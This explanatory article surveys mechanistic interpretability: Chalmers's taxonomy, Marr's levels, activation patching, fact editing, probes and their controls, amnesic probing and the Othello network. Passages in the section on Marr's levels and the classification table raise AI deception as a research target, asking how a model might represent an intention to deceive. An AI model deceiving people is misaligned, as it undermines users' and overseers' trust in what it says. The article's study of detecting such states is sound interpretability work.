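# Algorithmic, representational and conceptual interpretability: three ways of explaining what happens inside an AI system

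## What do the three kinds of interpretability explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what an artificial intelligence system does by the mechanisms inside it. This is necessary because engineers choose the training procedure and the data, but what the system learns is stored in millions or billions of numbers that no person wrote or can simply read. Researchers who study those numbers have at least two aims. Some want to find the procedure by which the system gets from its input to its output. Others want to know what its internal states stand for.

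In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers named these pursuits algorithmic and representational interpretability. He split representational interpretability into a conceptual part, which deals with single concepts such as "cat" or "plus", and a propositional part, which deals with whole claims. Conceptual interpretability is therefore a branch of representational interpretability rather than a third kind.

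### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the results and passes on a new list. The multipliers are the network's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. An activation is the number that one unit of the network produces for a given input, so it changes with the input. The activations of a layer together form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit.

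Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and revises that vector layer by layer. The final vector at the last token yields a probability for every possible next token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ in two steps, leaving out a normalising operation:

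$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. "Attn" stands for a group of attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give each position (only itself and earlier ones, in a model that predicts the next token) and brings in information from them in those proportions. "MLP" stands for a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms each position separately. Both components add their output to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the initial token vectors plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. Researchers can therefore study the contribution of one component at a time.

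A single unit often responds to more than one concept. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also look for directions in activation space. A direction φ is a fixed pattern spread over many units, and the product φᵀ*h* measures how strongly the pattern is present in an activation vector *h*. If the product is high whenever a text concerns Paris and low otherwise, the direction may be related to Paris. The idea that concepts in general lie along straight directions is a hypothesis with known counterexamples.

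### Changing a state while the network runs

A high reading along a direction shows only a correlation. The network might carry information about Paris without using it. To find out whether later steps depend on a state, researchers change the state while the network runs and observe what happens downstream. They may delete a component's output or push the activations along a chosen direction. In activation patching, they take an activation from one run and put it into another.

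*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used patching to find where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. The procedure has three runs. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle", and the experimenters store all the activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model loses information about what the sentence is about. In the last run, they start from the same noisy input but restore the clean activation at one chosen token and layer, and the model computes everything after that point as usual.

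Let *P* be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, *P*\* its probability in the corrupted run, and *P*\*(*h*) its probability when the experimenters restore state *h*. Then

total effect = *P* − *P*\*

indirect effect of *h* = *P*\*(*h*) − *P*\*

A large indirect effect means that restoring this one state, while the others stay damaged, recovers much of the correct answer's lost probability. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Across 1,000 factual statements, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect, the drop in probability caused by the noise, of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half the drop.

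### Chalmers's divisions

Chalmers first distinguishes explainability from interpretability by who wants the explanation. Explainability is for users, such as a loan applicant whose application a model rejected and who wants an explanation she can understand and, if necessary, contest. Interpretability is for theorists, who want to know how the system works and can accept a technical explanation, such as one in terms of vectors.

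Behavioural interpretability uses only a system's inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability also uses its weights and activations. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, draws the same distinction between "black-box" and "inner" interpretability, and argues that outward behaviour cannot show whether a system is intelligent. He criticises a Microsoft study that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 based on its answers to novel tasks. One of his comparisons is with Clever Hans, a horse that tapped its hoof fourteen times when asked for seven times two. Hans was picking up unintended cues from people who knew the answer. A horse that could multiply would have tapped the same number of times, so no one could tell from the taps alone whether Hans was doing arithmetic or reading cues.

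The example only partly supports Grzankowski's argument. The investigators exposed Hans by putting blinders on him and bringing in questioners who did not know the answers, without ever looking inside him. Well-chosen behavioural tests can therefore rule out a mechanism if somebody has thought of it and knows what to vary. The case for looking inside is stronger when nobody has a good guess about what the alternative might be, which is common with large language models.

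Mechanistic interpretability can be divided into algorithmic and representational work. Algorithmic interpretability is the search for the procedure a network carries out. Some researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" to mean only this. Sun and Toneva (2026), for example, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define its aim as discovering "a succinct algorithmic process" that explains a model's decisions on a task. Chalmers uses the term more broadly, for any explanation by internal mechanisms, including explanations of what the internal states represent. Barez and colleagues also include the study of representations, but they require interventions to support causal claims.

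Representational interpretability can look for single concepts, such as "Paris", or for whole propositions, such as "Paris is north of Madrid". Unlike a concept, a proposition can be true or false, and a system might believe it, doubt it or aim to make it true. A list of active concepts is not enough to identify a proposition, since "Paris", "Madrid" and "north of" also make up the false claim that Madrid is north of Paris. Propositional interpretability has to recover both how the concepts combine and the system's attitude to the result.

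The whole scheme looks like this:

```
Explaining an AI system
├── Explainability (for users)
└── Interpretability (for theorists)
    ├── Behavioural
    └── Mechanistic
        ├── Algorithmic
        └── Representational
            ├── Conceptual
            └── Propositional
```

Chalmers published the scheme in early 2025 as a draft, with notes for sections he still meant to add, and a philosopher writing in 2026 cites it as a preprint. Chalmers does not present the lower branches as rivals. He thinks an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's actions better, while an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals can give reasons that people can follow.

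Researchers use the word "representation" in two senses. In machine learning it commonly means any pattern of activations, whether or not the pattern stands for anything. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* uses the word this way when it describes patching as copying "a set of representations", meaning vectors, from several adjacent layers. Chalmers uses the word only for something that stands for something else. Such a representation has a vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and a content, which is what the state represents. For example, a vector at layer 15 could be the vehicle, and the Space Needle its content.

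In the loose sense, a network is full of representations by definition, so a study of them need not be representational interpretability. In the strict sense, researchers must argue that a given state has content, and they disagree about what would make such an argument good. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a paper that classifies objections to machine consciousness, notes that AI researchers and neuroscientists use the notion everywhere, although what counts as a representation is far from established. Patching alone does not settle what a state represents. Meng and colleagues showed that the model's answer depends heavily on a state at layer 15, but the content of that state could still be a landmark, a city, a claim that links the two, or something people have no word for.

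### One prompt, several questions

Suppose a model receives the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and continues with "Paris". A tourist who wonders why she should trust the answer is asking for explainability. She needs a source she can check and an explanation in ordinary words rather than an account of attention heads. The explanation might be that the tower's location comes up often in the model's training text.

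A behavioural researcher would vary the wording of the question and record the model's answers. He might ask which city to visit to see the tower, put the question in French, misspell the name, or mention Rome in the sentence before. He would then describe which conditions produce "Paris" and which produce something else. Two models could give the same answers under all these conditions and still compute them differently.

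The answer to the algorithmic question is a sequence of operations. Meng and colleagues proposed one for facts of this form, tracing the Space Needle example. MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, receive a vector that encodes the subject and output vectors that encode its properties. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

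Two further experiments support this account. When the experimenters restored the contributions of MLPs and attention separately, MLPs at the subject's last token had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. They then restored a clean state as before, but froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition. Clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those higher up kept most of theirs. This would be expected if the middle MLPs do the recalling, since a clean state below them helps only if they can act on it, while one above them already includes their output. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change. The account is still incomplete, because it does not explain how the model selects the tower's city from the other facts it has stored about the tower, such as its height or its architect.

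A conceptual answer would list directions in the residual stream and what each represents: one for the Eiffel Tower, another for Paris, and possibly one for being located somewhere. It would also give evidence that each direction represents that concept rather than a related one. The list could be correct even if the order of operations were still unknown.

An answer to the propositional question would combine a claim with an attitude toward it, such as the model judging that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Editing experiments provide evidence about whether models have anything of this kind. Meng and colleagues developed a method that replaces one fact with another by changing the weights of one MLP layer. According to the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they used it to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the new "fact"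 carried over to very different contexts. In a test of 7,500 false facts on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. If the method had only taught the model to repeat a string of words, it should have succeeded much less often when the wording changed.

But the edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the reversed statement, so changing both takes two edits. After the Rome edit, a prompt such as "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The method's limits surprised people and prompted a forum post titled *But is it really in Rome?* A person who believed the tower was in Rome could name the city when asked about the tower, and the tower when asked about the city. The edit seems to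 alter something narrower than a belief, a link from the tower to a city that doesn't work in reverse.

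## How do other researchers divide the field?

The distinction between a system's procedure and its representations predates Chalmers. Several AI researchers draw a similar one, which they take from the neuroscientist David Marr. In 1982 Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing system, such as the part of the brain that handles vision, requires analysing it at three levels.

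### Marr's three levels

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the level of computational theory, the register performs addition. At the level of representation and algorithm, it writes numbers in some form, such as decimal or binary digits, and follows a series of steps to add them. At the level of implementation, physical parts, such as metal gears or a silicon chip, carry out the steps.

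Computational theory also includes the reason for computing that function. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, illustrate this with a network of brain cells that helps move the eyes. The cells receive signals for eye velocity and send out signals for eye position, so they have to perform integration, the operation that gets position from velocity. With any other operation, the eyes would point at the wrong place. To learn this, a researcher has to study how eyes move as well as the cells.

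Marr put representation and algorithm on the same level, which makes sense because the steps of an algorithm depend on how its inputs are represented. Suppose the cash register has to add 89 and 12. In decimal notation, it can add 9 and 2 to get 11, write down 1 and carry 1, then add 8, 1 and the carried 1 to get 10, which gives 101. These steps don't work on LXXXIX and XII. With Roman numerals, the register could write out IX as VIIII, pool all the symbols, then trade five Is for a V, two Vs for an X, five Xs for an L and two Ls for a C, which leaves CI.

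The notation therefore limits which steps will work. But someone could discover that a register uses binary without discovering the order in which it adds the digits, so the notation and the steps are still separate questions. Not all questions about representation belong to the middle level. Bechtel and Shagrir point out that the computational theory of an adding machine already specifies that its inputs and outputs stand for numbers, and leaves only the choice of notation to the level below.

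### Splitting the middle level

The easy answers at each level do not fully explain a neural network. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, observe that engineers often fail to predict what a language model will be able to do, even though they understand the hardware, can write down the matrix multiplications that turn input into output, and chose the training objective themselves. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain that without some interpretation, a researcher can only say that the network's representations are its vectors and its algorithm is the whole calculation. This is true of every network, and it leaves open what the vectors stand for and what procedure the calculation carries out.

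Davies and Khakzar therefore split Marr's middle level in two. Semantic interpretation is the study of what properties a network has learned to represent and how they contribute to its behaviour. Algorithmic interpretation is the study of what operations the network performs on its representations and what algorithm those operations form. Researchers commonly describe mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, like working out what a compiled computer program does. Davies and Khakzar think this description clearly covers algorithms, but they find it less clear how it relates to the search for human concepts inside a network, especially when the researcher picks the concepts beforehand.

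In this division, semantic interpretation includes probes and sparse autoencoders. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few features in a large learned set. One such feature responds strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and in pictures.

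They place the search for circuits under algorithmic interpretation. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable operation. Their example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it finds the earlier "Durs" and predicts what followed it, "ley".

These categories roughly match Chalmers's representational and algorithmic interpretability. But Davies and Khakzar's examples of semantic interpretation are properties and concepts, such as object categories and parts of speech, and their scheme has no separate category for whole claims or for a model's attitude to them. Davies and Khakzar also class saliency methods, which mark the parts of an input that mattered most for an output, as "behaviourist". Many of these methods fall outside Chalmers's behavioural category because they use gradients, which researchers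 calculate from the network's weights.

Davies and Khakzar hope that researchers can eventually reunite the two halves of the field. They suggest doing this with causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler causal model whose nodes are representations and whose arrows are operations. When they wrote, researchers had tried it only on toy models or on one layer at a time.

### Sorting methods by level

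He and colleagues keep Marr's middle level undivided and sort research methods across all three levels. They assign behavioural experiments to computational theory. In one, researchers made images such as a cat with the texture of an elephant and found that image-recognition networks relied more on texture than on shape. They place probes, sparse autoencoders and attempts to reconstruct an algorithm on the middle level. Implementation covers the search for the neurons, attention heads or layers behind a function, for example by damaging one and checking which abilities the network loses.

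He and colleagues use deception to show how the questions differ between levels. At the top level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system and what makes a model lie or answer truthfully. At the middle level, they would ask how the model represents the true state of the world and an intention to deceive, and how it combines these into an answer. At the implementation level, they would ask whether those representations are in particular parts of the model or spread throughout it.

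He and colleagues think interpretability researchers have worked mostly on implementation and neglected computational theory, which can lead them to look for the wrong thing. For example, if a language model solves a simple cipher, researchers might look for a "cipher decoding" circuit. He and colleagues think it is better to start from what the model learned to do, which is to predict likely text, and ask whether it solves the cipher by searching for words that were probable in its training data.

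The two schemes sometimes classify the same research differently. Both papers cite a 2022 study of induction heads, the attention heads that make up the induction circuit. Davies and Khakzar classify it as algorithmic interpretation, while He and colleagues cite it as an example of tying a function to particular components, which is implementation. Both classifications are reasonable, since the study identified both the heads involved and what they do.

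Another example He and colleagues give of an implementation claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In Chalmers's terms this is a representational claim, because it names a vehicle (the neurons) and a content (the subject's grammatical number). Researchers also use the word "implementation" differently. Keller and Eisenmann use it for the physical substrate, which for a language model is computer hardware, whereas He and colleagues use it for the network's units, heads and layers.

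### How "mechanistic" came to cover so much

The label "mechanistic interpretability" is much younger than Marr's levels. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace it to Chris Olah and the Circuits thread, a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which then dominated interpretability research on images and were attracting growing criticism. In 2021, some of the researchers, who had since moved to Anthropic, gave the first explicit definition, comparing their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

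The research dealt with representations from the start, although the definition refers to algorithms. Barez and colleagues describe the Circuits programme as treating networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. A feature is an interpretable unit of a network's activity, often a direction in activation space. For example, the Circuits researchers found units in an image network that respond to curves, and followed their connections to later units that respond to more complex shapes. Calling a unit a curve detector is already a claim about what it represents.

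In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical meaning is research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad one includes any description of a network's internals. The other two meanings are cultural. The narrower refers to the work of a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject because they were concerned about the risks of AI, and the broader refers to all interpretability research.

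The study of induction heads qualifies under the narrow technical meaning, but a probe with no follow-up experiment does not. Some researchers want a stricter standard that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The study of induction heads would fail that standard because it does not explain how the model recognises that a pattern is repeating, or how it gets from the earlier token to its final prediction.

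The cultural meanings arose because two groups studied language models separately. Researchers in natural language processing had been analysing the insides of networks since about 2016 and had a popular workshop on the subject by 2018. When the Circuits researchers turned from images to language in 2021, they and their followers had similar goals and methods, often without knowing the earlier work. The boundary between the groups could be arbitrary. In a well-known 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer group, classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to Meng and colleagues, but classed their method for editing facts, which builds on patching, as non-mechanistic. Later the newer group attracted much of the field's funding and many of its students, and a growing number of language researchers adopted the label "mechanistic" too.

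### Recent definitions

Researchers have since tried to define "mechanistic" and have reached different answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a strict definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out its four conditions. A mechanistic explanation must be about the network itself, rather than, for example, the method for picking a word from its output probabilities. It must also refer to real entities inside the network, make predictions that can fail, and trace a causal chain step by step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these conditions to separate mechanistic from concept-based interpretability. A probe that detects "Paris" in a model's activations would not qualify as mechanistic by itself, because it finds a correlation but doesn't trace a causal chain.

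Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. They treat features as the basic unit of a network's representations, and circuits as features linked by weights. The three tasks they name are locating features, discovering circuits, and separating features that share a neuron. A researcher could complete the first or third without knowing what algorithm the network runs, so the definition is too narrow to cover all three.

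The same mixture appears in newer work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the field as the study of what algorithm a model implements, but counts the use of sparse autoencoders to break up representations among the field's advances. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues cover circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders in one chapter on mechanistic interpretability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists features, circuits and learned algorithms together as "internal mechanisms", and notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Sun and Toneva likewise find no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and ask instead when two models share an interpretation. They define the field by its search for algorithms, but state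 their conditions for a shared interpretation in terms of how similar the models' representations are.

Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, treat features and circuits as parts of one description of a network's internal mechanisms. They mainly distinguish methods that only describe a network from methods that intervene on it. A probe can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers then intervene along the direction it found. This distinction is useful for grading evidence, but it is separate from Chalmers's, because pushing activations along a direction can support either a claim about what the direction represents or a claim about what the network does next. Researchers still have to say which claim they are making.

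The table below classifies the same pieces of work under each scheme. Some entries apply a scheme's definitions to work that the scheme's authors did not discuss.

| Piece of work | Chalmers | Davies and Khakzar | He and colleagues | Is it "mechanistic"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model picks the right verb form | Behavioural | Behavioural | Computational theory | No |
| Training a probe to tell whether a subject is plural | Conceptual | Semantic | Representation and algorithm | Chalmers: yes. Barez and colleagues: only with an intervention |
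| Finding a Golden Gate Bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder | Conceptual | Semantic | Representation and algorithm | Usually yes, but Barez and colleagues want an intervention to support causal claims |
| Finding neurons that encode whether a subject is plural | Conceptual | Semantic | Implementation | Chalmers: yes. Barez and colleagues: only with an intervention |
| Identifying induction heads | Algorithmic | Algorithmic | Implementation | Yes, unless the standard is a complete path from input to output |
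| Working out the steps by which a model chooses a verb form | Algorithmic | Algorithmic | Representation and algorithm | Yes |
| Finding out whether a model intends to deceive, from its internal states | Propositional | Semantic, with no category of its own | Representation and algorithm | Chalmers: yes. Barez and colleagues: only with an intervention |

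## When does an internal state represent something?

Researchers who say that a state represents something can be wrong about what is represented (the content) or about which state represents it (the vehicle). Neurons that seem to encode whether a sentence's subject is plural might instead respond to something that usually goes with a plural subject, such as a noun ending in "s". Or the network might represent the subject's number in other units that nobody examined.

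### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" makes these mistakes harder to notice. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that it sometimes refers to part of a model, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. For example, "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" found at a certain layer is a vehicle, but "features such as curves and colours" are contents.

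Because of this ambiguity, a "nonlinear feature" could be either a property that takes a complicated calculation to work out from the input or a property that the network stores in some form other than a single direction. A network might do a complicated calculation and then store the result along a single direction, which would make the feature nonlinear only in the first sense. Similarly, two models might "share a feature" because both represent positive sentiment, even if they do it with quite different patterns of activity.

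Williams and colleagues use the distinction to separate two lines of research. One studies what contents models learn, for example whether a language model represents causes and effects in the world or only which words tend to occur together. The other examines the form the vehicles take, for example whether they are single neurons or directions spread over many neurons.

### Three conditions

In *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Harding turned ideas from the philosophy of representation into tests for language models. She proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares these conditions with its own.

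Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature. Its sensor carries information about the room's temperature because the sensor's state varies with it, and the heating system uses this information to switch on and off. The sensor can also misrepresent the temperature. If someone holds a candle under it in a cold room, the heating switches off. The thermostat's plastic casing also carries information about the temperature, because it expands slightly in the heat, but it represents nothing because the heating doesn't depend on it.

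The misrepresentation condition is the least obvious of the three. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains that, unlike information, a representation can be false. The sensor above the candle gives accurate information about the air around it, so it is wrong only if its job is to represent the room. If error were impossible, a unit that responds to cats and to foxes at dusk would always correctly represent "cat or fox at dusk", and we could not say that it had misrepresented a fox as a cat.

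Philosophers disagree about whether this belongs in a test. Harding includes it because she thinks representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, arguing that researchers don't need it to tell whether a state is a representation.

The conditions also don't settle why a state represents one property rather than another correlated with it. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine that a bank's neural network gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's connections and weights, but these don't answer her question. With different training data, the same initial program could have scored people's political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the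 meaning of such an output depends partly on things outside the network, such as its history.

Each of Harding's conditions requires a different kind of experiment. Probes test whether a state carries information. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers remove or change it and observe the output. To test for misrepresentation, they look at cases where the state doesn't match the facts and check whether the network's behaviour follows the state.

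Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain which claims such evidence supports, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism behind refusal.

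### What a probe measures

To train a probe, researchers run many inputs through a network, store the activation vector *h* at one layer each time, and label each vector with the property they are interested in. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then learns to predict the label with the formula

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Suppose the property is a word's part of speech. Each row of the matrix *W* is a direction for one part of speech, and *Wh* scores each part of speech by how strongly *h* points in its direction. The vector *b* adds a constant to each score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the probe predicts the labels of new words well, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover their part of speech.

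But a probe might succeed because it has learned the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "ran", for example, might be tagged as an adjective wherever it occurs. No rule of grammar connects these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

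They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and got 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. On another task, finding which word in a sentence each word depends on, the larger probe learned the random rule slightly better than the real one (93.0% against 92.3%). Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

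Selectivity can also mislead, because it assumes that a probe learns a random rule with no help from the activations. But activations often identify the word, which lets the probe look up the tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.5% on a random part-of-speech task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang saw a sign of this problem when they compared ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, perhaps because it made the identity of each word easier to read.

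Researchers therefore need a control that fits the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by using a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

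A score can also mislead because the input already gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing every probe with a floor, which is how well some simple part of the input predicts the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the whole input predicts it. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

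Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate, and probed them for a quantity they needed to weight the studies. When the kind of data changed, the network recovered about as much of the available information as before, even though the probe's score (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The new data contained less information, so the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score was 78% of the way from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after it. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models in the same way. Some of their claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

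### Removing the information

Even a well-controlled probe tests only the information condition. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it from the network's activations and checking whether its predictions got worse. BERT is a language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it.

"Amnesic Probing" first trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech. It then projected the activations to remove the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. It repeated this until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Deleting any directions can damage the model's predictions, so as a control it also deleted the same number of random directions.

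With its activations intact, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The table shows what happened when Elazar and colleagues erased six properties. All figures are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Always guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
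| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity (person, place and so on) | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the boundaries of phrases far better than guessing, yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Erasing information about the 12 basic parts of speech, however, lowered its score by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Erasing grammatical relations produced the largest drop, but this is weaker evidence than the size of the drop suggests, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions and removing that many at random lowered the score almost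 as much.

The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the test. In these runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Erasing information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 points, and erasing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Erasing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it predicts a hidden word from its surroundings.

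Erasure may also fail to show which property a state represents. Grammatical role, for example, correlates with position in the sentence, so removing one may remove some of the other. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the network the true labels back and retraining its last layers. This restored the lost accuracy for most properties, but they acknowledge that the erasure may still have removed something unrelated. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding objects that this kind of erasure cannot distinguish the property researchers have in mind from another that accompanies it.

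### Do concepts lie along straight lines?

Linear probes and erasure are both used to find directions, and they work best if the linear representation hypothesis is true. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) states this hypothesis informally as the idea that language models represent concepts linearly. In the hypothesis's universal form, every concept a model represents has a direction φ, so that φᵀ*h* measures how strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis describes the vehicles that carry a model's concepts but doesn't specify which concepts the model has.

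Linear probes often work well, and researchers can often change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. This is good evidence that many concepts have directions, but it doesn't show that all of them do, and there are reasons to doubt it. On a straight line, the days of the week can't all sit next to both of their neighbours, so a circle, which needs two dimensions, would suit them better. Some researchers describe concepts as clusters of activations rather than directions, and Ma and Wolfinger themselves define a concept as a region of the space.

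Experience with steering models also counts against the universal form. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that methods usually assume a concept has one direction, fixed across contexts and located in a single layer. Critics have challenged these assumptions, and some newer methods adapt the direction to the context or use nonlinear operations. A concept may also have more than one representation in the same model.

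Both positive and negative results are hard to interpret. Ma and Wolfinger cite work showing that some geometric patterns reported for related concepts also appear for random sets of concepts, because the space has so many dimensions. When a linear probe fails, the researcher may have been looking for the wrong content, as happened with a network that plays Othello.

### The Othello network

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an 8 × 8 board. On each move, a player places a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some calculation. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random games. The games were written as lists of moves such as "E3, D3", and the training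 data never included the board itself.

Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and its error rate over all openings was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20% of tiles at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% error for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. They concluded that the network represents the board, but nonlinearly.

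To find out whether the network uses this information, they edited it. They chose one tile, say a white disc on E6, and changed the activations *x* in small steps until the probe read the disc as black:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. They edited a chosen layer and every layer after it, because later layers add information that the edit hasn't changed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper. Several layers write parts of the board on it while others are reading from it, so editing one layer has some effect, but editing several layers works better.

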